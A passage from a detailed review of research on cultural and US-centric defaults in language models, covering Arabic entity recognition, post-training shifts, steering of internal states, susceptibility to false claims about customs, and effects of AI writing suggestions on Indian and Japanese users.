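Even when a model has seen an Arab name many times, it may fail to recognize it. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, extended CAMeL to 58,086 entities in both Arabic and English. In one of their tests, the model reads a post and has to pick out the dish, place or person it mentions. The researchers put Arab and Western entities into the same posts, then repeated the test with English translations. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B gave the right answer:

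| Type of entity | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Men's names | 75.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Places of worship | 82.5% | 83.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
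| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |

In Arabic, the model did much better on Western items than Arab ones for only three of the eight types, and it did slightly better on Arab authors and drinks. The gaps in English were small. The model could pick out almost all the Arab places in English, so unfamiliarity with Arab places in general does not explain its mistakes in Arabic.

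Naous and Xu counted how often each entity appears in mC4, a large collection of web text that they used as a substitute for the models' private training data. Models did poorly with some very rare entities and best with those that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. But their accuracy in Arabic dropped steeply for entities that appeared more than a million times. Many of these are ordinary Arabic words that also serve as names.

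The Arabic word "makloube", for example, is the name of a popular rice dish but also means "flipped". Such words mostly appear in training text with their ordinary meaning, so the model learns to associate them with that meaning. Arabic also lacks capital letters, which in English distinguish the name "Mark" from the verb "mark". But capitals explain only part of the difference between the languages. When the researchers ignored capitalization, common English names still changed their grammatical role much less than Arabic ones.

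Arabic usually spells Western names by their sound, and a word like "lasagna" has no other meaning in Arabic. Some names are exceptions, such as "Ben", which in Arabic letters can also mean "son of" or ground coffee.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing Arab places with each other. Among the most frequent place names, most models identified nearly 90% of those with no other meaning. On names that are also ordinary words, even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70%. Llama's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% for some countries where many place names are ordinary words, and it was highest for the Comoros, where the names come from the Comorian language. Both groups of places are Arab, so a general preference for the West can't explain the difference.

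A multilingual model learns from Arabic together with Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish, which also use the Arabic script, so the same written word can have more meanings. Naous and Xu give the example of Ouazzane, a Moroccan town whose name matches a Persian word for "weight". Models did worse with Arab places and dishes whose names appeared often in these other languages. The effect was weaker for people's names, perhaps because speakers of those languages use many of the same first names.

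The way a model divides text can make the problem worse. Before training, developers build a vocabulary of word pieces, called *tokens*, by repeatedly joining letters or pieces that often occur together. A very common word becomes a single token, so the model receives the same token whether the word means "flipped" or the dish, and has to infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. A rarer name usually consists of several tokens, and that combination seldom appears except as the name.

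Consistent with this account, models did worst with place names that were a single token, especially if the token was also an ordinary word. Models with a medium-sized Arabic vocabulary did best with single-token names, and those with very large ones did much worse. But single-token words are also the most common, so it is hard to separate the effect of being a single token from the effect of the word's other meanings. The models with different vocabularies also differed in training data and size.

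These recognition problems seem to affect which entities a model favors. In the fill-in-the-blank test, models favored Western entities most often over the most frequent Arab ones. Translating the posts into English greatly reduced the preference for Western names and places, with scores falling to between 15% and 30%. Models still favored Western food and drinks too often in English, so the Arabic spelling can't be the main cause for those categories.

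CAMeL's scoring method may also account for part of the effect, because it averages the probabilities of a name's tokens. Once a model has written the first half of a long foreign name, it can easily predict the second half, which raises the average.

The same research group found the opposite of the English result in nine Asian languages, where translating the posts into English made models favor Western entities more. Words with several meanings may therefore be a bigger problem in Arabic than in those languages, where the subject matter of the English training text may have the stronger influence.

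### Longer lists of answers

Post-training changes the default again. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen base models with the assistants built from them on LocQA's locale-ambiguous questions. Because a base model may not recognize that it should answer a question, they first gave both kinds of model three examples unrelated to any country, such as "What planet is closest to the Sun?"

Global Bias measures how often a model gives the US answer beyond what chance overlap would explain. In every model family, the assistant had a higher Global Bias than its base model. Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones, both before and after post-training. However, most assistants treated countries that share a language more evenly than their base models did.

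The researchers attribute both changes to assistants listing more answers than base models do. If someone asks in Italian for the emergency number, a base model might reply "112", while an assistant might say that it is 112 in Italy, 911 in the United States and 999 in Britain. The second reply counts toward the US default, although it contains the right number for Italy. In French, a base model that answers only for France leaves out every other French-speaking country, while an assistant that lists France, Belgium and Canada treats those three alike.

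Mor-Lan and colleagues suspect that post-training rewards such lists because they seem helpful and inclusive. They found that the more a model's lists grew, the more its Global Bias rose, with a correlation of 0.95. List growth had a weaker correlation, 0.47, with fairer treatment of countries that share a language, and this could be due to chance (p = 0.146).

The first correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding the US answer to a list makes the reply both longer and more American. In languages spoken in several countries, longer lists can also raise Global Bias by themselves.

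Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that assistants consistently choose the United States as the extra example, but LocQA shows only that assistants add the American answer, not that they add it more often than the answers of other foreign countries. The judge checked only for the US answer and for answers from countries where the language is spoken, so it would have missed the 999 for Britain in the Italian reply.

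### Japan and the United States after fine-tuning

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their assistant versions, in English only, on CROQ's 1,320 questions, which tell the model to choose a place. On average, references to Japan rose from 148 in the base models to 341 in the assistants, and references to the United States rose from 299 to 343.

The researchers describe a sharp increase for both countries, but the evidence for the United States is weak. References to it fell in four of the eight pairs. The base models also left an average of 243 questions without an identifiable place, compared with 13 for the assistants, so fewer of their answers could count toward any country. For every 100 questions with an identifiable place, post-training raised references to Japan from 14 to 26, while those to the United States went from 28 to 26.

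After post-training, models mentioned India, Germany, Mexico and Russia less often on average. Mentions of China rose, but only because of the three Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba. The smallest of these mentioned China 32 times before post-training and 310 times after. All three mentioned the United States less often, so post-training can also move a model away from a US default.

For most models, researchers can compare only the start and end of post-training. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes OLMo models at intermediate stages, which makes it possible to see when the change happened. The table gives the number of references per 100 questions with an identifiable place, calculated from the researchers' counts. Each cell shows the base model, then the model after supervised fine-tuning, then the finished assistant:

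| Model | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 → 12 → 13 | 8 → 49 → 45 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5 → 28 → 17 | 19 → 30 → 29 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5 → 32 → 37 | 26 → 17 → 13 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 5 → 37 → 34 | 26 → 17 → 26 |

Japan's largest increase in all four models came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. Later training usually changed much less. The United States also gained heavily at this stage in the two OLMo 2 models. In the OLMo 3 models, its raw count rose slightly, from 186 to about 212, but only because the models named a place for more questions. The OLMo 3 base model named no place for 608 of the 1,320 questions, so its starting figures are the least certain.

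### Naming more countries less evenly

In six of the eight pairs, the assistant named more different countries than the base model. One might take this as a sign of less bias. But the assistants usually spread their references less evenly, which the researchers measured with *normalized entropy*. A value of 1 means that a model mentions every country on its list equally often, and a value near 0 means that it nearly always mentions the same one. The usual formula is:

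normalized entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ÷ ln n

Here n is the number of different countries the model names, and pᵢ is country i's share of all the references.

During supervised fine-tuning, the number of countries OLMo 2 7B named rose from 102 to 151, but its entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 because its references were spread less evenly. For a simpler example, suppose a base model names four countries 25 times each, which gives an entropy of 1. If it names eight countries after post-training, one 65 times and the other seven 5 times each, its entropy falls to 0.64 because most references go to a single country.

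Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that entropy fell for all eight pairs, but it rose for one of the Gemma models, from 0.70 to 0.71. The measure also falls when a model adds several countries that it mentions only once or twice, even if its mentions of the main countries are as evenly spread as before. Some of the decline may therefore come from longer lists rather than a stronger preference for Japan.

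A similar narrowing happens with choices unrelated to countries. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They called a choice biased if the model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. In OLMo 3 7B, this happened for 17.8% of the requests before post-training, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 51.5% at the end of post-training.

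The researchers then put each request into everyday situations, such as asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. Most of the repeated answers that fine-tuning had added no longer dominated. The share of requests with a dominant answer that stayed dominant after the rewording rose only slightly, from 9.8% in the base model to 12.6% in the final model. The more reliably an answer stayed dominant, the more often it matched the base model's most common answer.

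Every CROQ prompt instructs the model to choose the place itself, much like a request for a random butterfly. Japan's gain during fine-tuning may therefore depend on that wording, and might shrink if people asked about family life or festivals more naturally. This is a guess, because Vo and colleagues did not test countries separately.

### Who writes and rates the answers

A single fine-tuning example can sometimes determine which answer a model gives most often. OLMo's fine-tuning data includes a request for a random number with the reply "how about this random number: 42?" The base model always answered 1, but the fine-tuned model answered 42 in 73% of cases. Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of the repeated answers to a single example. They think most come from patterns spread across many examples.

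Developers rarely say much about the people who write and rate answers for fine-tuning, but NVIDIA is an exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 40,476 comparisons in which people chose the better of two replies. NVIDIA hired more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions through the companies Scale AI and Translated. The raters were therefore not all American, but the number of countries doesn't show how evenly the work was spread among them.

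The languages were less varied than the raters. About a fifth of the comparisons were in languages other than English, and 30% of those were in Chinese. The 13 languages included Korean, Spanish and Indonesian, but not Arabic, Hindi or any African language.

A varied group of raters could still leave a US default in place, because they chose between replies that other models had written. If both replies to a question about taxes assume the United States, a rater in Kenya can prefer one or reject both, but can't add a better answer. For the multilingual part, the raters had instructions to mark down replies in the wrong language, but a reply in perfect Korean that gives American tax rules would pass that check.

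The method Wang and colleagues used to filter out careless ratings could also remove local knowledge. Three to five people rated each pair, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. If four raters live in countries where a reply is correct and the fifth lives where it is wrong, the fifth person's rating is the most likely to be dropped. The researchers did not examine whether this happened.

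Some developers replace human raters with a model. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used collections from 2023, contain GPT-4's judgments. The raters' nationality then no longer matters, but any assumptions about the user in GPT-4's judgments may pass to models trained on them.

Raters can also come mostly from a few countries for practical reasons. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, most of them in the United States and Britain, because those were the people available. It used their ratings to evaluate models, not to train them, but companies that need thousands of raters quickly may face the same constraint.

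### Training data or post-training

The comparisons of base models with assistants show that the default changed, but not which part of post-training changed it. Neither team retrained a model with different example answers or different raters to see whether the default changed. The link between longer lists and the US default is only a correlation across about a dozen pairs of models.

Differences in the prompts could account for some of the change. The CROQ researchers gave the base models sample questions and answers, two of which named a country, and discarded replies that repeated those countries. To check the effect, they gave the finished OLMo assistants the same prompts. The assistants still mentioned the United States and Japan often, so the prompts don't fully explain the change, although they affected the smaller models more. LocQA's comparison was closer because both kinds of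 model were given the same three examples, though as a conversation for the assistants and as continuous text for the base models.

Evidence on other kinds of bias conflicts about which stage matters more. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven base models and the assistants built from them which of two countries had acted more justifiably in incidents such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Qwen 2.5's base model was neutral toward China, but its assistant favored China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region, though only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China.

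Taking a country's side is different from assuming that a user lives there, but Qwen 2.5 also mentioned China far more often in CROQ after post-training, which suggests that post-training can affect both. The study's title goes further than its evidence, because Bladon and Bent did not examine the people who produced the post-training data. They also acknowledge that the base models may have had preferences that their questions did not reveal.

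*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment that people also make. It used a stronger method called cross-tuning, in which researchers fine-tune different base models on each other's instruction data. If a bias comes from the instruction data, a model fine-tuned on that data should acquire it. But the models mostly kept the biases of their base models, whichever data they were fine-tuned on.

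Pretraining and post-training probably both contribute to cultural defaults, in different ways. In CROQ, the average base model already mentioned the United States more than any other major country, which suggests that the training text is one source. In three of the eight pairs, Japan overtook the United States only after post-training, and the OLMo results suggest that the example answers played a large part in Japan's rise. On practical questions, post-training seems to add the American answer to longer replies. A cross-tuning experiment with LocQA and CROQ could test this account by showing whether the preference for Japan, or the added American answer, depends on the base model or the fine-tuning examples.

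## What happens inside a model when no country is given

When a model gives an American answer to someone in another country, it may not have learned the local answer, or it may have learned it but not used it. When a researcher asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color pumpkins are, it answered "orange", although most pumpkins in Japan are green. It answered "green" once the question mentioned Japan, so it had learned the local answer. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* and measure how often stating the country makes such a difference.

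### Local answers that appear when the country is stated

The researchers gave seven models questions with two possible answers, usually one American and one local. For example, the model had to say whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". The questions were about names, cities and general culture, and the languages were English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. For Turkish, the researchers calculated:

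gap = share of local answers in English after "I live in Turkey" − share of local answers in Turkish with no country stated

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 for the multilingual model Aya 8B in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in Llama 3.1 70B.

Part of the gap may come from the language, since the prompts that state the country are in English and the others are not. A model that performs poorly in Bengali would show a gap even if it made no assumption about the country. GPT-4o also refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt didn't state a country. Refusing is sensible in that case, but it adds to the gap.

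The results are stronger evidence that Gemma 2 9B fails to use knowledge it has than that it defaults to the US. It chose the local city 100% of the time when the question named a country but 43% of the time when it didn't, so it had the knowledge. That 43% is not far from the 50% expected from guessing, and when the questions were in English and named no country, the model chose the American answer only 60% of the time.

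The gap also shrank greatly when the researchers put just one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city.

### Everyday advice for 75 countries

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents CultureLens, a test that covers far more countries and includes requests for advice as well as choices. It has 9,261 everyday situations based on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that describes customs in different countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas, people in Indonesia don't open gifts right away.

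The researchers could add a sentence that set the scene in Indonesia, stated the custom, or falsely claimed that people open gifts immediately. For some situations they could also add a relevant value, such as avoiding offense. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote all this material from the Atlas, and three people who checked a sample found that it reflected the customs well.

Arif and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B, all in English. Each model wrote advice in its own words and, separately, chose between two options. Two model judges then decided whether the written advice matched the documented custom, and human raters agreed with each judge about 86% of the time. The table shows how often the advice matched:

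| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| True custom | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and true custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Naming the country raised the share of advice that matched local custom by 15 to 23 percentage points. The name alone does not describe the custom, so the model must already have learned something about it. But between a quarter and two-fifths of the advice still did not match. The model may not have learned the custom in these cases, or it may have learned it and left it out.

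Some of the failures were of the second kind. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, a film and a long walk, but not the documented custom of spending time with family. When the prompt also mentioned a relevant value, Gemma put visiting family first. Across the situations that had a relevant value, adding it to a prompt that already named the country improved the advice by 8 to 13 points.

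When no country was named, the models' advice fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States better than the other 70 countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 points. Naming the country cut the difference to between 6.9 and 8.7 points, because it improved the fit much more for the other countries. The difference was far smaller when the models chose between two options, and it disappeared for Gemma. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss a default that appears when a model writes freely.

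To see what the default consists of, the researchers read 45 pieces of advice that did not fit the country in question. All but one recommended a specific behavior that conflicted with that country's customs. The recommended behaviors resembled the etiquette of an informal, punctual office. For example, the models advised using a colleague's first name and called a 15-minute delay unprofessional.

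These manners are common in Germany and Sweden too, and both countries are in the group of 70, so the comparison doesn't separate a default toward English-speaking countries from a more general Western one. The source may also exaggerate the difference, because a guide written for Australians is likely to focus on foreign customs that would surprise them, and an English-speaking default is most likely to get those customs wrong. The questions were also all in English, which is itself a clue to the country.

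### How far a country's name moves the model

A model processes text in a series of *layers* (Llama 3.1 8B has 32). At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called its *internal state*. Researchers can read and change these numbers only if the model's developer has published the model. The models they have examined this way are small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The leading chatbots may leave less of their knowledge unused, since the gaps Veselovsky and colleagues measured were smaller in larger models.

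Arif and colleagues recorded the state just before the answer began, with and without the sentence naming the country. They then calculated how far that sentence had moved it:

relative shift = distance between the two states ÷ length of the state without the country

Suppose a state had only two numbers, 3 and 4, which gives it a length of 5. If naming the United States changes them to 3 and 5, the state moves by 1, a relative shift of 0.2. If naming Indonesia changes them to 5 and 4, the state moves by 2, a relative shift of 0.4.

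In all three models, naming the United States produced the smallest average shift of the 75 countries. That shift was about half the average for the 70 countries outside the English-speaking group in Llama and Gemma, and about three-quarters of it in Qwen. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models already assume the United States, so naming it changes little. Canada and the United Kingdom were also among the four smallest shifts in every model, but New Zealand had only the 31st smallest in Gemma. The default therefore seems to center on the United States rather than cover all English-speaking countries equally.

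Countries with larger shifts also gained more from being named, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across the three models. The correlations were only slightly lower without the five English-speaking countries. These correlations make it more likely that the shift reflects something about the model's advice, but they don't prove that one causes the other. Another weakness is that the researchers measured each country's shift only on that country's own situations. Naming all 75 countries in the same situation would show whether the small American shift comes from the country or the situations.

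*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar default with a different method. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks a model's internal state into simpler *features*, each tending to respond to one topic. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B responded to olives and olive oil, and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The researchers identified the features that best distinguished 22 countries and built a typical pattern for each.

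They then gave the model creative writing prompts that named no country and compared its responses with these patterns. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%, compared with about 4.5% each if the responses had been spread evenly. However, the method matches every response to some country, even a story with no cultural detail, so the 60% total may include many such responses.

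### Smaller cultures and larger neighbors

Even when a question names a country, a model may first represent a different country's culture. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe another model's internal states in English, one layer at a time. They applied it to questions about ten countries, including questions about everyday life from BLEnD that name the country. Asked about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "hotteok", a filled pancake. But the descriptions of layers 10 to 14 mentioned snacks in Japan, and Korean snacks appeared only at layer 18.

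The right country appeared later for cultures with less text online. In Llama, China and the United States first appeared at about layer 13 on average, Azerbaijan at layer 18, and Algeria at layer 22. Averaged across all layers, the descriptions identified Spain 53% of the time and Algeria only 7%.

The wrong descriptions often named a larger neighbor or a whole region. For Algeria they included North Africa, France and Morocco, and for Azerbaijan, Russia, Turkey and the Caucasus. GPT-4 had made similar mistakes in its answers to BLEnD's questions about Azerbaijan, so such substitutions may begin in the middle layers and sometimes persist into the answer.

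Japan was the most common wrong culture in Llama, whichever country the question was about. This seems to conflict with CultureLens, where the same model appeared to assume the United States. The questions may explain the difference. Many of BLEnD's questions ask for an example of a local food or festival, much like CROQ's open questions about culture, where Japan also came up often. CultureLens asks how to behave, which a model can answer without referring to any particular place.

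The model writing the descriptions may also have its own bias toward Japan. Yu and colleagues found that its descriptions resembled the explanations Llama later gave for its answers more than descriptions made from unrelated science questions did. This shows that the descriptions carry real information, but not that every country they mention was present in Llama's states.

### Bringing out local knowledge by steering

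Veselovsky and colleagues looked for the layers of Gemma 2 9B where a clue about the country affects the answer. They used pairs of prompts like the one about George and Sergey, with numbered options in English and lettered options in Russian. They then copied the internal state from the Russian prompt into the English one, at a different layer each time.

When the state was copied from an early layer, the model usually kept its English answer, George. When it was copied from a late layer, the model gave the letter that answered the Russian prompt. Copying from roughly layers 23 to 30 of 42 made the model more likely to choose Sergey by his number in the English prompt. The state at these layers therefore carried the Russian setting but not yet the finished answer. Stating the country affected the same layers as changing the language, but more strongly.

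This suggested that the researchers could supply the country without mentioning it in the prompt, a method called *steering*. They calculated the average difference that a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" makes to the internal state, then added it while the model answered:

steering vector = average state with the country − average state without it

new state = old state + α × steering vector

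The number α sets the strength. The table shows how often Gemma gave the local answer:

| Type of question | No country | Steering | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Culture questions written by a model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering recovered about two-thirds of the difference for cities but a fifth or less for the two sets of culture questions. A vector made only from questions about names worked nearly as well on most other questions, and one made from English prompts also worked in other languages. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it made the answers more American.

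Even a vector averaged from other countries raised Turkey's score from 56% to 68%. Such a vector might only make the model avoid the American option, so the researchers repeated the test with options from several cultures and found a similar improvement.

Steering may work better than stating the country when a model writes stories. Stating the country made the stories more alike and more stereotyped, whereas steered stories stayed almost as varied as those written with no country given. A model judge also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture, but the researchers did not ask people from these cultures to read them.

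Khanuja and colleagues built steering vectors from the features they had found and compared steering to prompting with "I am from" followed by the country. For Gemma 2 9B, two model judges rated the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, with the rest tied. They also found that it included uncommon cultural details more often.

The benefit varied by country. For Thailand, steering won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost three, which suggests that the model contained more information about Thailand than its usual output reflected. For Egypt, steering alone won five and lost 11, but steering combined with stating the country won 13 and lost five. These comparisons depend on the judges' idea of each culture, and a judge could mistake a text full of local references for a faithful one.

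### False information about a country

In CultureLens, any local knowledge that naming the country brought out mostly failed to protect the models from false claims about customs. When the prompt named the country but gave a false custom, the share of advice that matched the real custom was 32 to 47 points lower than when the prompt only named the country. In the two-option version, the models chose correctly 29% to 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, Llama had correctly written that it is polite to decline a second helping in Sweden, but it wrote that declining is impolite when the prompt included the opposite claim.

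Arif and colleagues then left the false sentence in the prompt but prevented Llama and Gemma from using it while they wrote the answer. On questions that the models had answered correctly from the country alone, this raised the share of correct advice from 26% to 89% in Llama and from 18% to 86% in Gemma, so the models had retained the correct information even when the false claim overrode it.

That recovery is not very surprising, because a model that can't use a sentence is much like one that never received it. The more informative result is that blocking the sentence in only a few layers produced most of the full effect, 73% in Llama (layers 12 to 15) and 86% in Gemma (layers 18 to 23). The models also processed true and false claims about customs at the same depth, so they seem to do little to check a claim before using it.

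The way the prompt presented the claim affected the models' answers more than whether the claim was true. When the prompt attributed the false custom to "a guide to local customs", the models gave correct advice 5% to 8% of the time. When the user added a sentence doubting the claim, Llama gave correct advice 43% of the time, Gemma 60% and Qwen 91%. A chatbot that searches the web may therefore repeat a mistake from a travel site even if it would have answered correctly without searching.

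The default can also lead a model to reject a real custom. When the prompt stated a custom that conflicted with the model's usual advice but named no country, the models followed it in only 61% to 67% of cases for countries outside the English-speaking world. Naming the country raised this to between 88% and 92%. For example, Qwen called a Saudi gesture for "come here" incorrect or even rude, but accepted it when the prompt mentioned Saudi Arabia. A Saudi user who describes the gesture without saying where they live may be told that they are wrong.

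### Fine-tuning against false customs

Arif and colleagues tried to correct these weaknesses by fine-tuning the models on situations from 67 countries, with example answers written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training on prompts that named only the country improved the advice for those countries by 5 to 12 points. But it made the models even more likely to accept a false custom. When given one, they advised correctly only 4% to 15% of the time.

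Adding examples that corrected a false custom raised this to between 85% and 93%. The result was about the same for eight countries left out of the training, including Indonesia, so the models had learned a general way of treating claims rather than facts about particular places. But the models also rejected some true customs. When the prompt stated the country and a true custom, the share of matching advice was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than with the original models.

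The training also made the models less likely to respect individual wishes. If a host asks a guest to keep their shoes on, the guest should do so even where people normally take them off. The original Llama recommended doing what the person had asked in 75% of such cases, but the version trained to correct false customs did so in 26%. Adding examples of genuine requests to the training raised this to 100% but reduced resistance to false customs by about 3 points when the country was named and 14 when it was not.

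The fine-tuning also changed Llama's advice when the prompt named no country. Training only on prompts that named a country raised the share of matching advice on prompts that didn't from 43% to 65%, and the benefit of naming the country fell from about 16 points to about 4. Llama may have learned what kind of advice the Cultural Atlas tends to support, and so replaced its old default with a new one. It can't have inferred the right country from prompts that didn't mention one, although some situations may have contained hints.

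## Effects on users outside North America and Europe

Tests of cultural defaults measure what models write, but not how that writing affects users. The best evidence of effects on users comes from experiments that compare what people write with and without a model's help.

### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States to write four short texts in English, each at least 50 words long. The participants described their favorite food, public figure and festival or holiday, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

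The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write alone. When someone in the first group paused, GPT-4o offered up to ten words to continue the sentence. The writer could accept them with the Tab key or keep typing.

The first food GPT-4o suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Its instructions did not mention a country. In an earlier trial, the researchers had added "Give American suggestions" and seen no difference, because the model already defaulted to Western suggestions and switched to Indian ones only when the text provided Indian context.

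| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the model | 53% | 42% |

Suggestions cut the writing time by 35% for Indians and about 30% for Americans, and the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans gained more. They base this on a different measure, which divides writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted:

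productivity per suggestion = words written per second ÷ suggestions accepted

This measure is hard to interpret because the speed includes words that people typed themselves. Two people who both write 0.3 words per second would score 0.10 and 0.05 if one accepted three suggestions and the other six. The researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions to make the comparison fairer, but the problem remains in the other texts. The more direct results are that both groups saved a similar amount of time and that the Indian texts contained more of the model's words.

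### Whether Indian writing became more American

To compare the texts, the researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each one into a list of 3,072 numbers, much as Chang and colleagues did with metaphors. They then calculated the *cosine similarity* of each Indian text and each American text on the same topic:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1.

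The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 when nobody had AI suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did. The two groups wrote more alike with suggestions, but these averages don't show which group's writing changed. Similarity could also have risen because both groups copied from the same source, and texts within each country became more similar too.

To find the direction, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts by Indians who had suggestions with texts by Americans who did not, and then the reverse. The table shows how much the similarity rose above its level without suggestions, measured in standard deviations:

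| Who had suggestions | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|
| Both groups | 0.44 |
| Only the Indians | 0.22 |
| Only the Americans | 0.12 |

With AI suggestions, Indians' writing moved closer to the way Americans write unaided (an effect size of 0.22), while Americans' writing moved less toward that of Indians (0.12). The researchers therefore conclude that Indian writing shifted toward American writing. However, both effects are small, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between them is reliable. They also treated thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

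The Indian participants also used more of the model's words, so their texts had more opportunity to change. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as part of the finding, not a flaw, since greater reliance on AI is one way a model's defaults could spread. That is reasonable for studying what happens in practice, but it leaves open whether the same amount of AI text would change Indian writing more than American writing.

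A second test also suggests that the differences shrank. The researchers trained a simple program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written each text. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5% for those written with them. For the emails, which did not require mentioning food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them. Always guessing the larger group would have given an accuracy of about 55%, so the program could barely identify the writer's country from emails written with suggestions.

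Corrected grammar does not fully explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. Vocabulary also changed. Without suggestions, Indians repeated words more than Americans did, but this difference disappeared with suggestions.

The researchers also read the Indian participants' texts about food and festivals. Without AI suggestions, people writing about Diwali, the festival of lights, mentioned details such as worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, presents and family gatherings. Descriptions of biryani, a rice dish, written with suggestions named fewer regional styles and used more words like "rich" and "aromatic". The loss of detail was only partial, as one published example written with suggestions still mentions oil lamps and fireworks.

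The evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about is much weaker. Sushi appeared as a favorite food in three texts that Indians wrote with suggestions and in none that they wrote without them. The share of texts featuring Christmas rose only from 12.5% (3 of 24) to 14% (5 of 36). The share featuring Indian public figures fell from 54% (13 of 24) to 44% (16 of 36), which could easily be chance. Nobody wrote under both conditions, so there is also no way to know what any individual would have written without help.

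### A partial replication

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same tasks for 73 Indians and 76 Americans. The Indians again accepted more suggestions and kept more of the model's text than the Americans did. Because everyone in this study had suggestions, it doesn't test whether the suggestions made Indian writing more American.

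Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", which were GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. In both countries, people who saw a chart relied on the model's text about 20% less on average. Most of the suggestions had little to do with the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked as a general reminder to be careful. Participants' texts became more distinctive with the simple chart, but not when the chart also showed their own values for comparison.

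### Work emails in Japanese and English

Researchers need to vary a model's style to show that it causes the change. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues did this in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), with 86 Japanese and 89 American employees who wrote in their own languages. Each person wrote three emails to a supervisor, one asking a favor, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. They wrote the first alone. For the other two, they could start from an AI-generated draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic.

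The researchers counted expressions that soften a message, such as apologies and "would it be possible to", per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of them. The table shows how this count changed when the same people used a draft:

| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

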